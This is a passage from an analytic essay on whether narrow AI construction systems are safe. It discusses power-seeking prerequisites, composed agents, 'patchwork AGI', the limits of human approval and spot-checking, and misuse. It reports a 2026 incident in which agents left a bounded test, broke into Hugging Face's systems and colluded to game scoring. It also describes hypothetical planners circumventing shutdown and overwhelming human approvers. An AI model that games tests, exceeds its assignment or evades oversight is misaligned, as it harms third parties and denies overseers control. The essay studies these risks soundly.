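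The sale of access to general models has also changed how they compare with specialists on cost. In the earlier illustration, a general method cost 50 units to acquire and 0.1 for each kind of subproblem, so it was more expensive than separately trained specialists for a project with only 10 kinds. Once an AI company has paid the 50 units and sells access to its model, an engineering firm pays little more than 0.1 for each kind. The 10 kinds then cost the firm little more than 1 unit with the general model, compared with 10 units with specialists. Much the same change led Drexler to revise his account of AI services after GPT-4.

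Narrow systems can still be faster and cheaper to run, and engineers can test them more thoroughly because they accept fewer kinds of input. A firm that regularly designs antennas has good reason to use an antenna program. A general model can also run that program and use the result. This is efficient, but it means the general model controls the narrow one.

The fourth premise therefore holds for particular engineering skills but is doubtful for the whole job of an engineer on a new kind of project. Anyone who wanted a builder made only of narrow parts would probably have to choose that design deliberately, and accept higher costs and more human work while competitors used general models. The extra cost and work might be small for a footbridge, but could be very large for a factory on Mercury, which would involve thousands of kinds of subproblem, many of them with no existing data.

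## When a builder's motives become dangerous

Ngo thought an AI could understand people very well and still have little agency, so a builder that acquired broad knowledge along with its engineering skill might be harmless. The fifth premise of the argument for a narrow builder is that a system's motives can't cause a catastrophe unless it has general competence. To test this premise, we need to know what is required for an unintended goal to become a threat, and whether a system could have everything required without being general.

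The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) lists what an AI needs to seize power on purpose in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. It has to make plans, act on them, and stick to them long enough to finish, which any useful builder will probably do. Four other traits better distinguish dangerous builders from harmless ones: goals about the state of the world, a long time horizon, a model of people and of the system's own situation, and the means to act.

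### What fails when one is missing

A program that designs dams may be scored on a simulation of the drawing it has just produced. Nothing that happens at the river can raise that score, so the program would gain nothing by bribing an inspector or protecting its power supply. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described Google Maps in a similar way, in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. But if a program's score depends on how much water the finished dam holds back, a better dam would raise the score, and so would anything else that increased the amount of water or the gauge's reading.

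A goal about the world doesn't have to be the system's final goal. Carlsmith imagines an AI that only tries to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. If the judge would approve of a finished dam, the AI aims to finish the dam.

The time horizon matters because gaining power takes time, and using it takes more. In Carlsmith's example, someone has five minutes to fetch a coffee. World domination might make the coffee supply very secure, but it would take longer than five minutes to achieve.

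In a rough model, a builder can either start laying bricks at once or first spend *a* days acquiring more machines and then lay bricks *m* times as fast. Over a horizon of *H* days, acquiring machines first gets more bricks laid if *m*(*H* − *a*) > *H*, which means *H* must exceed a threshold of *am*/(*m* − 1). If acquiring the machines takes 30 days and doubles the speed, the threshold is 60 days. No increase in speed could bring the threshold down to 30 days, because the builder would have no time left to lay bricks.

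A machine can work on the same dam for ten years and still have a short horizon. If it compacts gravel and chooses each movement only for its effect on the current layer, its horizon is one layer. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that many of the tasks people want AI to do are short enough to give little reason for acquiring power on a large scale, though he makes exceptions, such as helping a company grow over five years. He also warns that training could produce a longer horizon than anyone intended, for example if a system learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future. A short horizon rules out only plans that take too long to pay off. According to Shah's summary of Drexler, a bounded service might still pursue resources or self-protection if they helped before its deadline.

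A system with no model of people can't plan to deceive or outmanoeuvre them. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why a search might leave out such plans. Most people who go to fetch coffee never think of taking over the world, and would reject the idea if they did. A burglar without a conscience may leave his neighbour alone only because he hasn't noticed how easy the robbery would be. A builder that knows nothing about people may be harmless only for the burglar's reason, and could become dangerous once someone supplies the missing knowledge.

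A system can't plan to prevent a shutdown if it doesn't know the facts of its own situation, including that it runs on particular computers and that engineers can switch it off or retrain it. It might still learn a habit that has a similar effect on a small scale. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for each load, and someone often stops it in the north yard. Training may teach the robot to avoid that yard even though it has no idea what a person is. This is a fault, but engineers can look for it without worrying that the robot will hide it.

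A system with no way to affect the world would be harmless whatever its goals, but few useful systems are like that. Even a program that only answers questions affects the world through the people who follow its advice, and Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that its summary of a plan might leave out a serious drawback. An AI that builds large structures can do much more than advise. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI could become dangerous without creating its own industry, because it could take control of machines people had already built. An AI that ran construction for a whole country would control such machines from the start.

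Having all four capacities doesn't guarantee that a system will seek power. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check the paperclip again and again, but would require a month away from home, so staying home is the better choice. Whether a system seeks power depends largely on how good its alternatives are, what it is unwilling to do, and how likely the attempt is to fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the more general inference from having goals to seeking power. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to worry about a system with all four capacities, but it isn't enough to predict what the system will do.

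### From a thermostat to a land agent

*AGI isn't just a technology* gives a chess program as an example of a system with limited agency. The table compares the chess program with a simpler system and three that might work in construction.

| System | What it aims at | Horizon | What it models of people and itself | Means to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | The present reading | Nothing | One switch |
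| Chess engine | A won position | The end of the game | An opponent's legal moves | Moves on a board |
| Crane-path optimiser | A fast, safe path in a simulation | One lift | Workers as moving obstacles | A path for the crane to follow |
| National supply planner | Materials that arrive on time | Months or years | Demand, strikes and holidays | Orders and contracts |
| Planner that must win land and permits | A finished railway | Years | Owners, officials, opponents, and its own part in the dispute | Offers, letters, lawsuits and money |

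The capacities don't appear in a fixed order. A thermostat can't plan, but it has something like a goal about the world, which the far more sophisticated chess engine lacks. The crane-path optimiser has to predict where workers will walk, but it can do so without representing them as people with opinions, because it only has to keep the load from hitting them.

The supply planner is a harder case. It aims at real deliveries, plans months ahead and places orders. It can still treat a dock strike like a storm, as a probability that a port will close. But unlike a storm, a strike can be a reaction to the plan, for example because the schedule cut dockers' overtime. If the planner learns to predict such reactions, it has begun to model dockers as people who respond to its decisions. It could then write a schedule they will accept, or time an unpopular change for a month when they can't afford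 to strike.

For the planner that must win land and permits, most of the important facts are about how people will respond. Its opponents may also object to the planner itself, and might ask a court to suspend it or persuade the government to replace it. A shutdown would block the railway just as a refused permit would, so a planner looking for ways around one could easily find ways around the other. Drexler's circuit designer made room for a component by the same kind of reasoning, but nothing in a circuit corresponds to a supervisor's off switch.

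A system that builds things has to model people when they can stop the work and their decisions depend on what the system does. The size of the structure matters less. The system may need to model people sooner when building a garage beside a hostile neighbour than when building a dam in an empty valley.

### Building where nobody lives

Mercury has no landowners, so a builder there could do without most of this knowledge. People on Earth would still have to agree to the project, but the project's owners could deal with them. If the factory imports its chips, the builder can treat them as supplies that sometimes arrive late, without knowing that somebody decides whether to send them.

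Space makes the other capacities more likely, however. The owners of a project that lasts more than a century have a reason to want a builder with a long horizon, and a factory with no mechanics nearby has to control its own machines. People would also find it harder to notice a problem and intervene. A builder that learned about its owners after 40 doublings would be in a much stronger position than one that learned about them in a warehouse on Earth. The safety of a builder in space therefore depends heavily on it never acquiring a model of people, and on it being unable to work one out from the messages and designs it receives.

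On Earth, human managers could keep the same separation. Suppose a railway crosses 100 plots of land, each owner independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to sell, and one refusal blocks the route. The chance of success is then only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a planner that ignored the owners would often be wrong. But the managers can give the planner a probability for each plot, which it can treat like the chance of soft ground when it chooses a route. People would still decide what to say to the owners.

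This works as long as the planner can't change the probabilities. If it also chooses how much to offer and when to announce the route, its search includes the owners' reactions. A manager who is behind schedule may see that as an improvement. So human managers can keep a large builder ignorant of people only if they keep doing work that a better-informed system could do faster.

### Agency from parts that lack it

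A company might connect several programs instead of building a single planner for land and permits. The first writes letters to councillors. The second predicts how each councillor would vote after reading a given letter. The third selects the letter with the most predicted votes in favour, the fourth sends it, and the fifth records the result to improve later predictions. The letter-writer only produces text and the vote-predictor only produces numbers, but the five programs together pursue a permit for as long as someone leaves them running.

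This is Yudkowsky's search for an *x* with a high *s*(*r*(*x*)), with each step in a separate program. Time limits on each program don't limit the whole system. In the million-step experiment, each call to the language model dealt with one move, but the run continued until the 20 disks had been moved. Carlsmith similarly says that his analysis applies to a whole agent, even if developers assemble it from modules.

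*Decomposing Agency* (2024) describes how goals, planning, knowledge of the situation and the ability to act can come from different sources. A company has no mind, but it has a legal goal, such as maximising value for shareholders, and its board of directors plans how to reach it. Software built around a language model is often similar, in that somebody writes down the goal and the model generates plans for reaching it.

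Separating these functions could also make a system safer. People can work out how to break into a house without wanting to, and may use the answer to choose better locks. A planner with no goals of its own could help in the same way. But *Decomposing Agency* concedes that developers may find it hard to build a strong general-purpose planner that doesn't pick up goals that distort its plans. Even a planner without goals is useful to an agent that has them. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes this point about language models, which could become an accelerant once more agentic AI systems arrive.

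Connecting parts doesn't by itself supply knowledge that none of them has. Termites together build a mound that none of them could design, but adding termites doesn't help the colony understand human laws. If the company replaced the letter-writer and the vote-predictor with a beam designer and a soil simulator, no arrangement of the programs would produce a persuasive letter. At least one part would have to contain information about people or be able to learn it.

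*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that agents which repeatedly sense, act and adapt could form a system with advanced causal reasoning and some awareness of its own thinking, even if each agent is much simpler. Interaction can produce abilities that the parts lack, and a collection that learns could also acquire new knowledge. But the argument is about possible mechanisms, and it gives little reason to expect that a collection of beam-design programs that don't learn would develop a model of how committees work.

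### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed recent account of composition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone.

In one example, agent A receives a request for a financial report and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. Each agent has a limited role, but together they can produce an analysis that none could manage alone. If a task is too hard for any available agent, the network can divide it again or find another specialist.

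Tomašev and colleagues expect financial incentives to move AI in this direction. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. A network could become general gradually as it gains specialists, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, since agents could buy the skills they lack from each other.

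There might be no obvious moment when this happens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members can't, across many subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also allow that the patchwork could include people, with a network setting its own objectives and hiring people only for physical jobs or narrow questions of expertise. Machines would then be coordinating people who do narrow tasks, whereas the third premise of the argument for a narrow builder has people coordinating narrow machines.

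A group can also reach decisions that most of its members oppose. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on groups whose beliefs and motives differ from those of their members. For example, a board of three directors should build a railway only if the land is cheap and a permit is likely. The first director believes both, the second believes only that the land is cheap, and the third believes only that a permit is likely. If they vote on each question separately, the majority answers yes to both. The board therefore builds the railway, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

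The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The financial report is an ordinary division of labour, and a group that can write one is still far from able to do everything people can. The group's members are also probably language models, which know a good deal about people before they join any network. The hypothesis is a serious problem for a builder made of language models in specialised roles, but much less of a problem for one made of antenna programs and crane controllers.

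### Fixed interfaces and human approval

Engineers can reply that they control which messages the parts exchange. If the beam designer accepts only spans and loads and returns only dimensions, it can't request help from another system with a committee. People can also approve every result before a machine acts on it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend similar controls. Their agents would work in an environment separate from the open internet, register for particular roles, and use only the tools those roles require. Requests between different parts of the market would pass through monitored gateways, and people would check outputs before they affected the real world. Tomašev and colleagues also think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate messages between agents more easily than the hidden workings of one mind.

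This reply is strong when the interfaces carry only a few kinds of numbers. It is weaker when agents exchange ordinary language, because the same channel can carry messages about a beam or about a councillor. The reply also assumes that nobody adds connections later, which holds for a fixed set of specialists but not for an open market, where agents are meant to form new partnerships.

It is hard for people to approve every important request when a project uses many agents. If 1,000 agents each make ten important requests an hour and each request takes a minute to check, the project needs about 167 people checking at all times. A manager could save money by checking a random 1% of requests. Each harmful request would then have a 1% chance of being checked, and a plan that required 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even that check might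 reveal nothing if the request looked harmless, such as buying a plot of land or writing a polite letter. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions.

In construction, people can partly avoid this danger by approving a design once and then letting machines repeat it. Approval is hardest to maintain on projects where plans keep changing, which are also the projects where a general agent would be most useful.

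### Do agents drive out tools?

In his essay, Gwern argues that people won't keep such limits for long. In this debate, a tool is an AI that calculates and reports, leaving people to act, while an agent acts by itself. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools.

One reason to remove people from an AI's decisions is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, making the rest of the process infinitely fast only doubles its speed. Competitors that remove the person can go much faster. Gwern also describes how people's role shrank when they teamed up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. Eventually, people's main contribution was preparing openings, and they lost games through mistakes as simple as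 clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which experiment to run next. Suppose a builder knows that the ground is firm at one end of a 1,024-metre site and soft at the other, with a single boundary in between. Finding the boundary to within a metre would take 1,023 boreholes if the builder chose every drilling point in advance, but only ten if the builder drilled in the middle and used each result to decide which half to drill next. Gwern adds that an agent can always just give advice, so in principle it can match any tool and sometimes do better.

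The boreholes also show the limits of the argument. A drilling program that halves the distance each time chooses actions for the information they provide, so it has some agency. But it has no use for a councillor, and it plans no more than ten holes ahead. Driverless taxis are a more impressive example. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) observes that they could never serve the public efficiently if passengers had to specify every action. The passenger gives a destination, and the car chooses the route and makes split-second decisions along the way. It can do this while planning only for the current journey and modelling little about people beyond how they move in traffic. Customers would rather have the ride than the directions, as Gwern says, but providing the ride doesn't require an agent with open-ended goals.

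Engineering firms also have reasons to prefer a predictable system to a versatile one. A firm that designs bridges may be liable for them for decades, and it has to convince an engineer or a regulator that each design is safe. If a crane controller takes three inputs with 100 possible values each, testers can simulate all one million combinations. They can't simulate every request to an agent that accepts any request in English. A faster system can still cost more overall. If a general agent saves $1 million on each project but adds a one-in-500 chance of a $1 billion failure, the added risk costs the firm an average of $2 million per project, which is more than it saves.

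Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That seems right for trading, where each mistake is usually small and every millisecond counts, but it is less convincing for dams. Even a firm that values predictability may remove people, because people are unpredictable too, and Gwern notes that human error now causes most airline accidents. Such a firm would tend to choose narrow automation for repetitive work. The case for a general agent is stronger when the surroundings keep changing, because no fixed set of tests covers the job.

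The tool itself might recommend that its owner let it act directly. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to find the best plan for using its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. If managers take two days to approve each order for steel, the cheapest plan for a railway may be to let the AI place the orders. The AI doesn't need a hidden motive to suggest this, and the owner may well agree.

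AI companies are already trying to build agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies do this because customers want agents, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like one. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler as treating agents as "a class of service-providing products", so customers can choose whether to buy one. A construction company could have an agent negotiate with suppliers while simple controllers run its cranes. But if the agent also commands the controllers, it can act through the cranes.

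### A bounded assignment in 2026

In July 2026, generally capable OpenAI agents were assigned a bounded cybersecurity test but went far outside it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August report that the agents had worked together for days to trick the test's scoring, as summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

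This is a problem for any safety case that rests on the task alone. A service may have a narrow job and a clear end point, but a general system can find ways to score well that its developers never considered. The incident also matters for the patchwork hypothesis, because the agents coordinated without authorisation. It is weaker evidence about long-term motives, since agents can do a lot of damage in pursuit of a test score without having any goal that outlasts the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to investigate what motives drive such misbehaviour and how training produces them.

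The incident isn't evidence that a narrow system would behave the same way. The program that designed NASA's antenna also searched for a high score, but it had no way to detect that other computers existed. OpenAI's agents already had the knowledge and skills to break into another computer. A builder made of language models would be more like those agents than the antenna program, even if each model were given only a narrow task.

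## Harm from a builder with no dangerous motives

A narrow builder may be unsafe even if its own motives can't cause a catastrophe. Machines without motives can still multiply out of control, make exactly what somebody ordered when nobody realises it is dangerous, or work for an owner who wants to do harm.

### Grey goo

The best-known example of runaway machines comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which imagines molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than solar cells could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere. This kind of scenario became known as "grey goo". Freitas prefers "global ecophagy", meaning that the replicators consume the living environment and turn it into more replicators.

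A replicator like this would need almost no intelligence. A bacterium can kill a person even though it has no plans and no concept of what a person is.

The replicator would have to live outdoors without help. It would need to get energy from sunlight or from the chemicals in living things. It would also have to find every element it is made of, separate it from whatever it was mixed with, and turn it into parts. Planners of lunar factories faced the same problem of closure, but here the whole factory would have to be microscopic. The replicator would also have to carry its own instructions, survive frost, sunlight, corrosion and microbes that might eat it, and spread to new places as it used up the material nearby.

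Survival matters as much as the ability to copy. Suppose each machine that survives a cycle makes one copy, and the others fail without making any. The population then grows only if more than half survive. If 60% survive, the population multiplies by 1.2 each cycle and grows a thousandfold in 38 cycles. If 40% survive, it multiplies by 0.8, and a population of a million dies out after about 62 cycles.

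### Growth without free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that nanotechnology doesn't need self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, announced the paper in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Drexler summarised the argument in a newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), saying that manufacturing systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had started sooner to describe a bulky desktop factory with tiny parts inside, about as mobile as a printer.

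A factory that could never survive outdoors can still grow its productive capacity exponentially. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes tiny robotic arms, mounted on two surfaces, that build more arms. Their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. If there is room for about a million arms, growth stops after 20 doublings. It also stops whenever somebody cuts off the power, the control signals or the supply of parts, which the arms can't make themselves. Freitas and Merkle therefore consider the system "inherently safe".

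The table sets out the design choices that separate the two.

| | Free-living replicator | Arms in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sunlight or living matter | External power supply |
| Materials | Whatever is nearby | Parts made elsewhere |
| Instructions | A full set in every copy | Signals from a computer |
| Movement | Spreads to new places | Fixed to a surface |
| Errors in the instructions | Pass to later copies | Engineers can correct them centrally |

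The last row matters because replicators that carry their own instructions could evolve. If a copying error disabled a limit on growth, the machines with that error would soon outnumber the rest.

Phoenix and Drexler make a good case that grey goo is unlikely to arise by accident from ordinary manufacturing. But Drexler accepts that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, so somebody could still build one deliberately. The argument about incentives also depends on where the factory is. Power cables and deliveries of parts are cheap on Earth but very expensive on the Moon, so builders there have good reason to make a factory that supplies itself. A fully self-sufficient factory on Mercury would be a free-living replicator by design.

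That factory would be less alarming than grey goo in one respect, since people can see a 100-tonne machine and have about two years to react before it doubles. They could also require every factory to wait for a coded signal from Earth before making each copy. A signal weighs nothing, so this would avoid shipping ever more chips. A narrow factory wouldn't try to defeat this lock, but the lock could still fail, and a factory with a failed lock would leave more descendants than the others.

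### The generator in the garage

A builder can also do harm while it remains under control. In John Wentworth's example, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works as intended, and its owner puts the plans online. The owner never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to raise the risk. Soon anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home, and the plans can't be withdrawn.

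The model has no hidden aims, and it would have answered any question honestly. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on its users asking the right questions. Most people can see how a table saw might hurt them, he says, but they want powerful AI for problems they can't fully understand, where the dangers are hardest to see. He would rather have designers build in the protection, as they do with saws that stop when they touch skin, so that users don't have to think of the danger every time.

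One commenter replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries because people learn from accidents. If every use of a system carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 uses is about 63%. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth with each use, the total chance stays below 10% no matter how many times people use the system. But people have to survive the early accidents and be able to correct their causes, which is less likely with bomb plans that are already online than with most generator faults.

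Another commenter pointed out that someone with a weapon design still needs materials, which are hard to get. This is a good objection to Wentworth's version of the story, but it is less reassuring about an AI that designs things and also runs mines and factories, since supplying materials is part of its job. A narrow purchasing program might process an order for something dangerous like any other.

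### Who would give the warning?

A better specification protects only against the dangers that somebody thinks of. The owner could have required a generator that nobody can turn into a weapon, but might have missed another danger, just as the specification for a footbridge might leave out the yearly regatta. Telling a narrow system to "do no harm" wouldn't help, because it has no way to test a generator against that instruction.

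It would be better if the system volunteered a warning. One reader of Wentworth's story tried GPT-3 with and without an added safety clause, and reported that some kind of caution appeared both times, though much sooner with the clause. This was a single informal trial, and GPT-3 was hardly a narrow system, since it had learned from an enormous variety of text. Another commenter suggested that an AI should discuss the generator with its owner, and help only once it believes the owner understands and approves of the consequences for society. To do this, the AI would have to understand those consequences itself.

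Some warnings need much less knowledge. A physics program could calculate how quickly a generator might release its energy and reject any design above a fixed limit, without any concept of war. Similar programs could check for fire, poisonous gas and radiation. But people would have to supply the list of hazards. To warn about something that isn't on the list, a system would need some idea of who will use the product, what else they might do with it and which results people would mind.

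Wentworth returned to the problem in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). In the comments, Buck proposed asking an AI whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Wentworth replied that this leaves out effects that people wouldn't notice but would be very unhappy about if they did. William_S suggested training an AI to criticise plans and rewarding it whenever its criticism convinced people that they wouldn't like the outcome. He conceded that it might also learn to make convincing objections to good plans.

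False alarms could make such a critic almost useless by tempting engineers to ignore it. Suppose one design in 1,000 is dangerous, and the critic always catches it but also objects convincingly to 5% of the safe designs. It would object to about 51 designs in every 1,000, and only one of those objections would be right.

A third participant, leogao, distinguished an AI that knows its plan has a terrible side effect from one that doesn't. A method for getting AIs to report what they know would help only with the first. A narrow builder doesn't know about most of the effects its work has outside its trade, so it couldn't report them.

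### The price of not understanding people

The programs that design Drexler's footbridge can't scheme against the planning committee, because they have no information about the town or the river. But suppose the cheapest timber preservative washes into the river, and a village downstream drinks the water. A carpenter might see dead fish and stop work. The design programs would not detect a problem, because every beam is strong enough, and if they received orders for 1,000 bridges, they would specify the same preservative for all of them.

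A builder without general intelligence poses no danger of scheming, but it also can't notice when its work is doing harm. Scheming and noticing harm require much of the same knowledge. For example, a system that understands villagers well enough to warn them about their water also knows some of what it would need to deceive them.

This is often still worth accepting, because a builder that can't scheme doesn't hide its mistakes. Buck argued that if an AI were seizing power and the people watching it didn't notice, the most obvious explanation would be that it was trying to stop them from noticing. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could take over without considering human resistance, as people can build a house on an ant colony, but he thought this substantially less likely. Johnswentworth disagreed, because he expects advanced AI to be so much more capable than people that it would have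 little reason to pay attention to them. His point hardly applies to a narrow builder, which people can switch off. The villagers can test their water and complain, and the builder won't dispute what they find. The most worrying remaining harms are those that appear only after the builder has finished a thousand bridges, and those that nobody can undo.

Drexler's 2019 report suggests combining safety with understanding by using a separate AI that learns from news, history, fiction and law to predict what people would approve of. Other AI systems could criticise the builder's plans. If the predicting AI expected people to be concerned but couldn't tell whether they would approve, it could ask them. Drexler points out that predicting how people would react to an event is different from predicting the event. The AI would predict that people wouldn't want a bomb in a neighbour's garage, but it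 could object to the generator only if something else had worked out that the generator could become a bomb.

This seems a sensible division of labour, and the critic wouldn't need to control any machinery. But it brings broad understanding back into the project. The project's safety would depend partly on keeping a well-informed system to a bounded task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to have a bounded task.

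### Whoever owns the builder

In his 2004 article, Drexler wrote that the main danger of nanotechnology comes less from accidents than from how people choose to use it amid economic and strategic competition. The same could be true of large builders. Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs the cooperation of thousands of workers, engineers and soldiers, who can strike, resign or warn the newspapers. A narrow builder can't object to an order for weapons, because it has no understanding of what weapons are for. It still needs people to solve new problems, and they could refuse. But if machines can share solutions, a growing builder needs fewer people per machine, so fewer are in a position to refuse.

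Rapid growth makes this worse. Suppose one owner starts with 1% of a country's industrial capacity and doubles it every year, while the rest of the country's industry grows by 3% a year. After seven years, that owner has more capacity than everyone else combined.

A builder can cause harm even if its owner doesn't intend any. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post about Drexler's report, describes a worry that AI services will be better at objective tasks, such as maximising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as making it act responsibly. A builder can precisely measure tonnes of steel and cost per kilometre, but it is much harder to specify how a new railway should make a town a better place to live. The owners may therefore gain much more from the builder than the town does.

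Drexler accepts that advanced AI services could make malicious people more powerful, but adds that the same services could help others detect and resist them. If many companies and governments had builders of similar size, none could easily overpower the rest. Large factories are also hard to hide, because they need land, power and raw materials. This argument is convincing as long as nobody gets far ahead. When capacity doubles every year, an owner with a three-year lead has eight times the capacity of the nearest rival. Inspectors can also do little if the owner is the government that employs them.

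Efforts to prevent misuse can also concentrate power. One commenter on the fusion generator story argued that it is mainly about dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, and recommended keeping powerful models closed and strictly limiting what released models can do. These restrictions would reduce the chance of someone building a bomb in a garage, but would also leave the largest builders under the control of the few companies and governments that already had them.
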